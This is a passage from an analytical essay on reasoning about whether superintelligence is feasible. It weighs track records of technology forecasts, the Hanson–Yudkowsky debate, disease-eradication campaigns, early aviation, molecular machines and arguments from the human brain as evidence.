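So careful comparison seems to be much better than a hunch, at least for conflicts. But eight conflicts is a small sample, and even experts who could recall two similar cases from experience were wrong two times in five. Those experts may also be better forecasters whatever method they use.

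The results carry over only weakly to questions of feasibility. A dispute between a union and an employer, for example, can end in only a few ways, and thousands of similar disputes have already ended in one of them. The causes are usually the same too, because people want much the same things in each dispute. But a machine that nobody has built may depend on something that none of its predecessors needed, as the nuclear reactor depended on spare neutrons from fission. Experts may also have no direct experience of anything closely analogous, as in 1933, when no physicist had worked on a nuclear chain reaction.

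### Scoring old forecasts of technology

To avoid the selection effect, researchers can take a set of forecasts that somebody wrote down in advance, and check all of them.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright attributes this higher rate to the fact that these technologies were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so the forecasters had a trend to follow.

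A much larger review came out of work for the US Department of Defense. One round checked 310 forecasts and a later one checked 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The journal article, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), compares nine attributes of the forecasts. Only two, method and time horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than others. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, compared with 14% for those of eleven years or more.

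*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) gives the most optimistic figures. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one. The average was 0.76, with 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with mainly physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles. Kott and Perconti's *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), written for the NATO Defense College, still puts accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

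One study puts the accuracy of long-range forecasts at 14% and another at 76%, and much of the gap could come from what they count as a success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted date, with a margin of 30% of the time horizon. If somebody in 2000 predicted a machine for 2020, it had to appear between 2014 and 2026, so the prediction failed if the machine appeared in 2010. Kott and Perconti would count that prediction as a success, because they only required that by 2020 anyone in the world had built and tested the full system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally.

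The forecasts also differed in difficulty. One of the 81 was that mortar rounds would be precision-guided, which was not a surprising forecast in the 1990s. Kott and Perconti make no allowance for how surprising a forecast was, so it is hard to say how impressive 0.76 is. They compare it with a study in which 13 of 18 predictions about mental health care, made in 1981, had turned out right thirty years later. Tossing a coin would get nine right on average. They also don't score what the forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since a country can suffer as much from a weapon it failed to foresee as from preparing for one that never arrived.

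None of these studies scored feasibility separately from timing. Kott and Perconti came closest, because they asked whether a working system existed, regardless of whether any army had bought it. But their question still had a deadline, so a technology that arrives in 2030 fails the test even though it was feasible. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This fits the history of fission fairly well, since physicists could see what a chain reaction required long before anyone could have predicted when one would be achieved. A predicted technology that hasn't appeared may be late, abandoned or impossible, and a proper test of feasibility would have to distinguish these cases. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found only a few systematic evaluations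 of long-range forecasts and concluded that they share many limitations.

Forecasts about computing have a good record, although Simon's predictions, which were also about computers, did not come true on time. If Albright is right about why the record is good, it is a reason to trust forecasts about AI only when they concern things that follow a steady trend, such as the price of computing power.

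### Choosing what to count

Even if every past forecast had been right, a forecaster would still have to choose which past cases to compare something new with. These cases are called a reference class, and the forecaster estimates the chances of the new thing from how often they succeeded. Anything belongs to many reference classes, and different choices can lead to very different estimates.

Superintelligence belongs to the class of things once called impossible, since some experts have said that nobody will ever build it. The success rate for that class is close to 100% if it includes only the famous examples, such as flight and atomic power. Superintelligence is also one of the goals that have been promised for decades. People have promised human-level machines since at least the 1960s, and machines far beyond human level for nearly as long. If this second class includes only goals that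 people are still promising, such as fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars, its success rate is close to zero.

Both rates are more or less true by definition, because success puts a project among the famous examples and removes it from the unkept promises, as happened with computer chess in 1997. Kahn and Wiener's list is a fairer reference class because they chose its items before anyone knew the results. But they chose developments they thought very likely within 33 years, and it isn't obvious that superintelligence resembles them in the relevant ways.

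*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts, mostly from late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argue at length over this problem. Both thought that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century, but they disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it suddenly became overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%.

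Hanson argued from history, counting four times when growth had sped up sharply, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected the next speedup to resemble these in certain ways, with the economy doubling every week to month. He also discussed Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use computers to build better tools, then use those to build still better ones. If any small group could race ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, his seemed well placed to do it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

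Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He accepted that past cases are a good guide when they all come from "a barrel of causally similar problems", but he thought they stop being one when the causes change. For example, people thinking at human speed had doubled the number of components on a computer chip at a fairly regular rate for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, there would be no reason to expect the old rate to continue. In an earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain*, he quotes a passage from Plato in which Socrates argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so the living must come from the dead. But nothing about sleep explains why death should work the same way.

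Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some details and keeps others. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which doesn't affect how heavy the hammer is to carry but matters a lot to whether the two would look good on the same wall. So he thought it was no use calling some features "deep" and others "surface". The features he used came from research on economic growth and had been tested by thousands of researchers over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own.

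Yudkowsky responded by asking where the categories came from. He wrote that to put brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because he is human and it has killed other humans, or because of what it does to nerves and muscles, even without having seen anyone drink it. Yudkowsky thought only the second kind of reasoning could work for something new.

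Hanson seems right that everyone has to choose which features to compare, and that a choice with a good track record deserves more trust. But that track record comes from economies in which people did the thinking, and superintelligence would change that. Yudkowsky's method also has a weakness, because he claimed only that it could give loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here", which are hard to check. He also wondered how such reasoning had fared in the past when it conflicted with extrapolation, and found it hard to think of an example.

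The nuclear chain reaction looks like a case where reasoning about causes predicted better than extrapolating from past results. All the nuclear reactions that physicists could produce in 1933 used more energy than they released, and Rutherford's conclusion that atoms would not be a practical source of power fit that record. Szilard reasoned about what could cause a chain reaction and correctly concluded that one was possible. But the same reasoning led him to beryllium, which turned out not to sustain one, and five years later he was ready to give up. His reasoning helped him decide what to measure, but it didn't justify much confidence in the result beforehand.

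Later writers have sometimes called any argument from past cases "the outside view" and treated the label as a reason to trust the argument. *Taboo "Outside View"* proposes dropping the phrase because people now use it for so many different kinds of reasoning. If writers instead named the class of past cases and explained why the new capability belongs in it, critics would at least have something specific to dispute.

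### Two histories of technology

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that much of the debate about artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, is really about history. They divide the debate into two sides: "transformationalists", who expect continued progress in AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who don't. They argue that each side assumes a story about how technology develops, and that technical knowledge can't show which story is true.

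The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the best-known argument that technological progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He accepts that any single technology improves quickly for a while and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks a better one then takes its place. The historian Henry Adams saw a similar pattern in the early 1900s. He extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

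The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, thinks that progress as a whole will level off too. In 2005 he fitted a curve to the growth of the internet and predicted that use would settle at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. Other sceptics cite economists who found that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, because each new idea takes more work than the last. Concluding from this measurement that AI will slow down as well requires assuming that machines won't do much of the research themselves.

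Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have the harder case to make. They argue that anyone who says artificial general intelligence is on the horizon must believe that intelligence doesn't have to be biological, that the patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. This seems a fair criticism of people who are certain about dates. It is less convincing as an argument about feasibility, because slow and irregular progress could still produce artificial general intelligence later. Nuclear power, for example, depended only on *k* being greater than 1, not on any law of accelerating progress.

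They also suggest that questions like these may never be fully answerable. Physicists did eventually answer the question of whether atomic power was possible, by counting neutrons. In 1933, though, someone might have called that question unanswerable too, and put the disagreement between Rutherford and Szilard down to their different temperaments and views of history, which would have been partly true. For superintelligence, nobody has identified a quantity equivalent to *k*, the neutron multiplication factor. Researchers can measure how well a system does on a given test, but they have no agreed theory of what score, on which tests, would mean that no fundamental obstacle remained.

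## What does a cured disease show about other goals?

An epidemic is a chain reaction, much like Fermi's with neutrons. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the average stays below one. Researchers therefore know roughly what a campaign against an infectious disease has to achieve, which makes these campaigns a good test of how far one success predicts another.

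Smallpox is the obvious success, although doctors never found a reliable cure for it. They vaccinated people until the virus could no longer spread. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, 10 to 15 million people were catching smallpox each year. The last natural case was in October 1977.

Many experts had not expected this. According to Healio (2013), many argued that eradicating any disease was technically impossible, and the decision to go ahead passed by only two votes. In the mid-1960s a growing number of scientists, including the microbiologist René Dubos, thought human germs were too well adapted to their surroundings for anyone to wipe one out.

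The eradication of smallpox shows that at least one disease can be eradicated. An online exhibit by Indiana University Libraries draws a broader conclusion, that the most important thing people learned from smallpox is that diseases can be eradicated. But *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in the WHO's history of the smallpox campaign, warns that the campaign "cannot serve as a template" for campaigns against other diseases, because smallpox had an unusual set of features that made it easier to eradicate.

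### Why smallpox was vulnerable

Suppose each case would infect *R* other people if nobody were immune, and vaccination protects a share *v* of the population. Each case then infects *R*(1 − *v*) people. The disease dies out when this is less than 1, so *v* must be greater than 1 − 1/*R*. For smallpox, *R* was about 5, so protecting a little over 80% of people would stop it. For measles, *R* is closer to 15, so the share must be over 93%.

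Four features of smallpox made this easier than it sounds:

- The virus had no animal host, so it couldn't survive in wildlife and come back. *Lessons and Benefits* put the chances of eradicating diseases that do have one, such as yellow fever and rabies, at nil with the technology of the 1980s.
- Cases were visible. People who could pass the virus on had a distinctive rash, so health workers could find them and vaccinate everyone nearby. They could stop an outbreak this way even in a country where far fewer than 80% of people were immune.
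- The vaccine was stable. It kept its strength in hot places where, as The Open University notes, refrigeration would have been impossible.
- Immunity was lasting. One vaccination protected people for years, so health workers didn't have to find the same person again.

Nobody designed the virus to have these weaknesses, and Quanta Magazine (2019) points out that scientists still don't know why it infected only humans.

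The smallpox campaign also had an excellent precedent. Most industrialised countries and some poorer ones had already got rid of the disease, so the campaign aimed to repeat that in the remaining countries with much the same vaccine. Even so, *Lessons and Benefits* describes success as uncertain until the final months.

### Malaria and polio

The WHO had started a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955. It too had source cases, places where spraying house walls with the insecticide DDT had stopped the disease from spreading. There was also a good theoretical reason to expect spraying to work, because a malaria parasite has to spend around ten days inside a mosquito before the mosquito can pass it on. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live for ten days. If spraying lowers daily survival to 60%, only about 0.6% do. These figures are illustrative, but George Macdonald made the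 same point with a mathematical model in the 1950s, which strengthened the case for the campaign.

*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the campaign permanently eliminated malaria from many regions. Elsewhere, the conditions behind the early successes didn't hold. Some mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, and mosquitoes in southern Mexico avoided it. In Southeast Asia and South America, the parasite became resistant to chloroquine, a standard drug. In parts of tropical Africa, a single case could lead to a hundred or more others, so a campaign there would have had to prevent over 99% of transmission, and it was obvious from the start that nobody knew how to do this.

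Nájera and colleagues blame "an exaggerated extrapolation of early local experiences". The planners assumed that they already knew enough and didn't need more research. The campaign also ran short of money after the United States stopped contributing to its special account in 1963. In 1969 the WHO's member states accepted that some countries couldn't eradicate malaria in the short term, and went back to controlling it there.

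This failure made it harder to fight smallpox. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, some aid agencies adopted a policy of not funding another eradication campaign. They reasoned from the earlier failure without asking what had caused it, even though smallpox, unlike the earlier disease, isn't spread by mosquitoes.

Polio looked much more like smallpox. Its virus has no animal host, and there are good vaccines against it. In 1988 the WHO's member states resolved to eradicate it by 2000. Mbaeyi, Kishore and colleagues (2026), in *Eradicating polio in Pakistan and other countries in the Eastern Mediterranean region*, put the number of paralytic cases that year at more than 350,000. In 2023 there were 12 confirmed cases of wild polio. Two of the three types of wild virus are gone, but type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

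Cases have risen since then, to 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) gives Afghanistan's total for 2026 as 42 by late October, twice its figure for all of 2025. Pakistan had confirmed 12 by 4 December, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). Together they had at least 54, already more than in all of 2025. The target date for eradicating type 1 is now 2027, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Shaping the path to a polio free world and beyond* (2025).

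| | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host other than humans | None | Mosquitoes | None |
| Visible cases | Distinctive rash | Fever like that of other illnesses, and some carriers feel well | Under 1% of infections cause paralysis |
| Main tool | Vaccine that survives heat | House spraying once or twice a year | Oral vaccine that needs refrigeration |
| Immunity | Lasting, after one dose | Partial, and fades | Needs at least three doses |
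| Result | Last natural case in 1977 | Eradication campaign ended in 1969 | Type 1 still spreading in 2026 |

Some officials deny that polio's remaining obstacles are technical. In the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Closing the final gaps*, Razia Pendse, a senior WHO official, calls them "gaps in political will". A lot of evidence supports this view. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) notes that the Taliban banned house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, and militants in Pakistan have killed police officers guarding vaccinators.

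However, smallpox teams also worked through civil wars, in Ethiopia and elsewhere. They needed to reach each person only once, and they could see where the virus was. Polio teams have to reach the same children several times, and the virus can spread without paralysing anyone (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025, *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*). The oral vaccine also contains live, weakened virus, which can start new outbreaks where few people are immune. A hostile government or militia therefore does more damage to a polio campaign than to a smallpox campaign, so politics and biology aren't really separate explanations.

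The best reason to think that people can eradicate wild poliovirus type 1 is that they have eradicated types 2 and 3. All three types spread the same way, and health workers fought them with the same kind of vaccine. The eradication of smallpox is much weaker evidence that people can eradicate type 1.

Even a careful comparison can miss a difference that nobody knows about. *Lessons and Benefits* calls it reasonably easy to stop the spread of guinea worm, a parasite people swallow in drinking water. Human cases fell from an estimated 3.5 million a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024. But since 2012 researchers have found the worm in large numbers of dogs, mainly in Chad, so it has an animal host after all.

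### A cure for hepatitis C and no vaccine for HIV

HIV drugs helped show how to cure hepatitis C. In the mid-1990s, doctors began treating HIV with combinations of drugs that block the enzymes the virus uses to copy itself. The hepatitis C virus also needs its own enzymes, and chemists developed drugs to block them.

The older treatment, up to a year of interferon and ribavirin, had harsh side effects and cured roughly half of patients. The new drugs, called direct-acting antivirals, cure more than 95%, usually in 8 to 12 weeks. In one trial published in 2014, a single daily pill cured 99% of the patients who took it for 12 weeks. This result is better than in the source case, HIV, where drugs keep patients healthy but don't cure them.

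The HIV vaccine is the best-known failure. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Her forecast, often misremembered as a promise of a finished vaccine, was only about a year off, since the first American trial began in 1987. But more than forty years later there is still no licensed vaccine. The most encouraging result from a large trial came in 2009 from Thailand, where a vaccine had reduced infections by 31%. A modified version failed in South Africa in 2020, and another large trial, Mosaico, was stopped in 2023 because its vaccine wasn't working.

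Heckler had good precedents, including vaccines against smallpox, measles and polio. But HIV copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, and some of those cells live for decades. Drugs can stop the virus from multiplying but can't remove those copies, so the infection usually returns within weeks if the patient stops treatment. The hepatitis C virus never enters the cell's DNA, so it disappears if drugs stop it from multiplying for long enough.

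This difference also makes a vaccine harder to develop. Most vaccines can let a few cells become infected, because the immune system then clears the infection. With HIV, a few infected cells may be enough to make the infection permanent. People also recover from measles, so a measles vaccine only has to prepare the body to do something it can already do, whereas almost nobody recovers from HIV unaided.

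It can't be the whole explanation, though, since there is no vaccine against hepatitis C either. Both viruses mutate quickly, which helps them escape antibodies. Hepatitis B, by contrast, leaves long-lived DNA in liver cells and drugs rarely cure it, but its outer protein changes little and the vaccine works very well. Whether a virus can hide in cells seems to matter most for a cure, and how fast its surface changes matters a great deal for a vaccine. So even for a single virus, a cure may be little evidence that a vaccine is possible, and vice versa.

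Whether work on HIV prevention counts as a success also depends on how the goal is described. Researchers still have no effective HIV vaccine, but they have found another way to protect people from infection. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who were given twice-yearly injections of the drug lenacapavir caught HIV.

### Cancer and the Moon

In January 1971 President Nixon called for a concentrated effort to conquer cancer, like those that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. He asked Congress for an extra $100 million and signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

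Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, said that an all-out effort at that time would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

Nixon's own examples support Spiegelman. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, Newton's laws were almost three centuries old and a Soviet cosmonaut had already orbited the Earth. The United States committed to building an atomic bomb only after physicists had counted the neutrons released by fission. In 1971, by contrast, nobody could explain in any detail what made a normal cell turn cancerous.

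The campaigners had some closer precedents. In the 1950s doctors had cured choriocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the placenta, with a drug, and by 1970 a combination of four drugs was curing about half of patients with advanced Hodgkin's lymphoma. It was reasonable to hope that other combinations would cure common cancers too. Drug combinations worked for testicular cancer later in the 1970s, but mostly not for lung, breast or bowel cancers that had already spread.

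The age-adjusted cancer death rate in the US rose from about 199 per 100,000 people in 1970 to a peak of about 215 in 1991, twenty years after Nixon's appeal. By 2022 it had fallen to about 142, about 29% below the 1970 rate. The American Cancer Society estimates that the decline since 1991 had prevented around 4.5 million deaths by 2022. A large part of the decline came from people smoking less, which didn't depend on knowing how a cell turns cancerous. Earlier detection and better treatment account for much of the rest. Because the population has grown and aged, annual deaths still rose from about 330,000 to more than 600,000.

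Spiegelman was right that there would be no quick victory. Some of the best later treatments came from the sort of knowledge he thought was missing. For example, researchers found that chronic myeloid leukaemia is driven by one abnormal protein, which cells make after two chromosomes swap pieces. The drug imatinib, approved in the United States in 2001, blocks this protein, and many patients now live about as long as other people their age. Drug companies have since made many other drugs that block the proteins driving a cancer, but most common cancers depend on several mutations and often become resistant to treatment.

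This doesn't mean Nixon should have waited, because much of the money paid for basic research, which helped supply the missing knowledge. The mistake was to expect results on the timetable of the Moon landing.

### Why some problems yield to directed effort

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that had put people on the Moon could not teach poor children in its own cities to read. He thought that in many cases nobody knew how to solve the problem, and that more money or better organisation wouldn't be enough. He agreed that politics was also part of the problem, but he didn't think the usual answer, that the country didn't care enough, was a sufficient explanation.

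In 2008 he and Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, published three rules for recognising problems that technology can fix. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* describes them as a guide to where such fixes should be applied and what to expect from them. In plain terms:

- The technology should itself contain most of what connects the cause to the effect.
- People should be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
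- Research is most likely to be decisive if it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Hill recounts the main example from *Three rules for technological fixes*, which compares childhood vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both extensively, but the research has improved vaccination far more. A vaccine works in much the same way whoever gives it, while a reading method that succeeds in one classroom may fail in the next because so much depends on the teacher and the children. Reading instruction has no standard core that researchers can keep improving.

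The rules fit smallpox very well. Malaria seemed to fit them too, since DDT was a standard product and health workers could count cases. But DDT worked only if mosquitoes landed on the sprayed walls and hadn't become resistant, so it solved less of the problem on its own than the planners believed. In 1971, progress against cancer could be measured clearly by counting deaths, but most cancers had no effective core treatment to improve.

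These judgements are easier to make afterwards. In 1984 an HIV vaccine would probably have passed all three tests, since vaccines were an established technology and trials could count infections. HIV was different because of a fact about the virus that applying the rules wouldn't have revealed. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz propose using the rules to screen technologies within a wider process of choosing between them. This more modest use seems right. If a project fails the rules, its supporters should explain the problem, but it may still fail after passing them.

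### From cured diseases to superintelligence

If it was a mistake to infer from the Moon landing that a cure for cancer was near, it is a much bigger stretch to infer from cured diseases that people can build a superintelligence. Nixon was at least comparing two large projects with fairly clear ends. People ended smallpox by finding the infected and vaccinating those around them until the virus had no host, and hepatitis C drugs work by blocking viral enzymes. Neither method is a step in building a machine that can think.

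People would build a superintelligence through organised research, as they do cures, with scientists forming ideas, testing them and building on what works. An advocate could point to this shared feature, but the malaria campaign and forty years of work on an HIV vaccine also involved organised research. A feature common to the successes and the failures can't explain why some succeeded. Organised research may well be necessary for building a superintelligence without being anywhere near sufficient.

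The end of smallpox was probably about equally likely whether or not superintelligence is feasible, because it depended on a virus and a vaccine. Perhaps it is slight evidence of human ingenuity. If that makes the likelihood ratio 1.05, someone who gave superintelligence a 50% chance of being feasible should raise that to about 51%.

Experts said that no disease could be eradicated, and the eradication of smallpox was enough to refute them. This example counts against anyone who thinks that superintelligence must be infeasible simply because eminent people say so. It has much less force against a sceptic who gives a reason, such as a supposed limit on what computers can do, because it doesn't help an advocate answer that reason.

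Smallpox is slightly more relevant to one sceptical argument, that evolution has refined the human brain for so long that engineers have no hope of surpassing it. This resembles the old view that germs were too well adapted for people to defeat, and smallpox shows that a long evolutionary history doesn't guarantee that something is beyond human reach. But destroying a thing is usually easier than building a better one. People eradicated the virus by breaking its chain of transmission, without having to design anything that did a virus's job better.

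Medical failures are equally weak evidence when sceptics use them against superintelligence. There is no HIV vaccine because of facts about HIV, such as its ability to hide in human DNA, and these give little reason to doubt that machine intelligence is possible. Spiegelman's objection is more interesting, since a sceptic could say that AI researchers have no equivalent of Newton's laws for intelligence. But Edward Jenner introduced vaccination in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. He didn't need a theory of immunity, because he could vaccinate someone, expose them to smallpox and see whether they fell ill. Apollo's engineers, by contrast, couldn't have reached the Moon by launching rockets in different directions. A missing theory matters less when trials are easy to run and their results show what to try next, so the sceptic would have to argue that building a superintelligence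 is more like reaching the Moon than like testing a vaccine.

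## What does a working example in nature prove?

People who argue that superintelligence is feasible can point to the human brain, a physical object that thinks, instead of relying on cured diseases. The first aircraft designers could point to birds in the same way. Such an example, like the stars for fusion, doesn't settle whether people can build the thing themselves. People argued about whether they could build a flying machine until the end of 1903, and in one case afterward.

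### Birds and the first aeroplanes

People in 1900 knew from birds that things heavier than air could fly. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb accepted that a mechanical bird would fly if it weighed no more than a real one and moved its wings in the same way. But he doubted that anyone could build a machine to carry a person without first discovering a new metal or force.

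Newcomb's main reason was a scaling law. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper's summary of his 1903 article, gives his example of a machine that fits in a match case and can carry one button. A copy twice as big might carry two or three buttons but never more than four, and after enough doublings the machine can't lift itself. He saw the same law in flying animals, which range in size from insects to the condor but get no larger.

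The geologist Joseph Le Conte had gone further in 1888 and used birds, which advocates cited as proof that flight was possible, to argue that aeroplanes were impossible. In an argument that a newspaper reprinted from Popular Science, he claimed that no animal weighing much over 50 pounds can fly, and that an animal's body is a far more effective machine than any people could hope to build. He estimated that a flying machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least 300 pounds, and concluded that it could never take off.

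Newcomb's law is correct for machines that fly at the same speed. But lift also depends on speed:

*L* = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *S* is the area of the wings, *V* is the speed through the air, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for air. A machine of twice the size needs eight times the lift. It gets four times from its larger wings, and the rest if it flies about 41% faster, since 1.41² is about 2. Flying faster takes more power, about 11 times as much in all, from a machine that weighs eight times as much. So the law shows only that a bigger flyer needs more power for its weight. Scientific American's *Flying* (1853) had already proposed this as the test, arguing that a machine with a lower ratio of power to weight than a bird's was bound to fail.

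The Wright brothers then supplied three things that nobody could get just by knowing that birds exist.

The Wright brothers first needed reliable data on lift. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. They also concluded that *k*, the air-pressure coefficient in the lift equation, should be about 0.0033 instead of the accepted 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour). Their 1903 aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and flew at about 30 miles per hour. If the lift coefficient *C* is 0.5, the corrected *k* gives a required wing area of about 505 square feet, close to what they built. The old value gives 333 square feet, which would have been too small to lift the machine at that speed.

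The Wrights also worked out how to control an aircraft. Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, steered by shifting his weight, and died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights twisted the wings to keep the machine level and linked the twisting to a movable rudder. HackerNoon's *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a repost of Wilbur Wright's account, describes their plan to practise by gliding from sand hills in light winds and flying on a rope over one spot in strong winds.

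Finally, the Wrights needed an engine with enough power for its weight. Theirs weighed about 180 pounds and produced about 12 horsepower, which was enough because their wings and propellers were efficient. Their rival Samuel Langley had an engine with roughly four times as much power for its weight, but his machine was flimsy and hard to control. It fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

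Newcomb published his 1903 article between Langley's first crash and the Wrights' flight. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how a pilot could ever stop, since a machine that slows down must fall "a dead mass". Lilienthal had already landed some 2,000 times. Newcomb still called his demonstration complete in a 1906 book, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted it against him when Harry Atwood flew between those cities in 1911. But Newcomb was less foolish than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* reports finding no source for the famous line in which he calls flight "utterly impossible", and the demonstration in his book covers only known substances, machinery and forces.

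He also complained that people answered his objections with "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He replied that mathematicians had solved far more complex problems than squaring the circle before they proved that nobody could square it. That argument still holds, but he was wrong about the engineering, and so was Le Conte. Le Conte was also wrong about animals, since the largest pterosaurs, flying reptiles that died out with the dinosaurs, probably weighed several times his limit.

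### Cells and molecular machines

Birds and airplanes turned out to have enough in common for birds to be evidence that airplanes were possible. In a later dispute about molecule-sized machines, it is still unclear whether the proposed machines are similar enough to natural ones.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. Part of his evidence was the ribosome, a structure in living cells that joins amino acids in the order specified by genetic instructions. The ribosome is one of many molecular machines in cells, and their existence shows that molecular machines are physically possible.

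Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and that the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley accepted that they do, but pointed out that they work in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water or any other solvent, and would position molecules mechanically, as a factory positions parts.

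This answer met the objection, but it meant the ribosome was no longer an existence proof for the proposed machine. A ribosome is an instance of a machine that builds proteins in water, but only an analogue of a dry machine that builds things out of diamond or metal. Smalley hadn't shown that the dry machine was impossible either, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could make, how fast, or with how many errors. Biochemists have since designed many new proteins that work, which is progress close to the natural example, but nobody has built a general assembler.

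### From brains to human-level machines

The argument from brains has to cross the same gap. AI Impacts sets it out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human brains prove that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Nobody knows of a reason to think that brains are near the limit of possible intelligence.
3. Machines have some advantages over brains. For example, they don't have to run on so little energy or be small enough to be born.
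4. So minds more capable than ours are very probably physically possible.
5. Because they are physically possible, people can probably build them.
6. Today's AI systems already do many of the things that human minds do, at some level, so modified versions of the same methods could probably match people.
7. So people can very probably build superhuman AI.

Even step 1 needs care, because no single brain is at human level on every task. A heart surgeon usually can't also design bridges and translate Finnish poetry. If a brain can hold the skills for only one career, a machine that could do any job might have to store far more than a brain does, and could cost more to run. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example. Together, people can do any task as well as the best person at it, and adding a task requires only one more person's labour. This makes step 1 hold, but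 an example made up of billions of brains is weaker evidence about what a single machine could do.

AI Impacts rejects one shortcut at step 5, which is to point out that people already make human-level minds by having children. It argues that being able to reproduce a brain doesn't obviously mean being able to make anything else with the same abilities. Pigeon breeders, for example, produced flying objects for thousands of years without getting any closer to an aeroplane.

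Step 6 is based on what machines have done, not on brains, and it is stronger now than when AI Impacts wrote it in 2022.

### Copying the brain, or copying evolution

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to explain how people would get from the brain to an intelligent machine. He gives two arguments that there will be AI "before long", meaning within centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. He counts a system as AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average person.

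The emulation argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and if they do, there will be AI. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. This approach is attractive because nobody would have to understand intelligence first. A brain contains its own wiring diagram, if anyone can read it, whereas a hash value doesn't show how to find its input.

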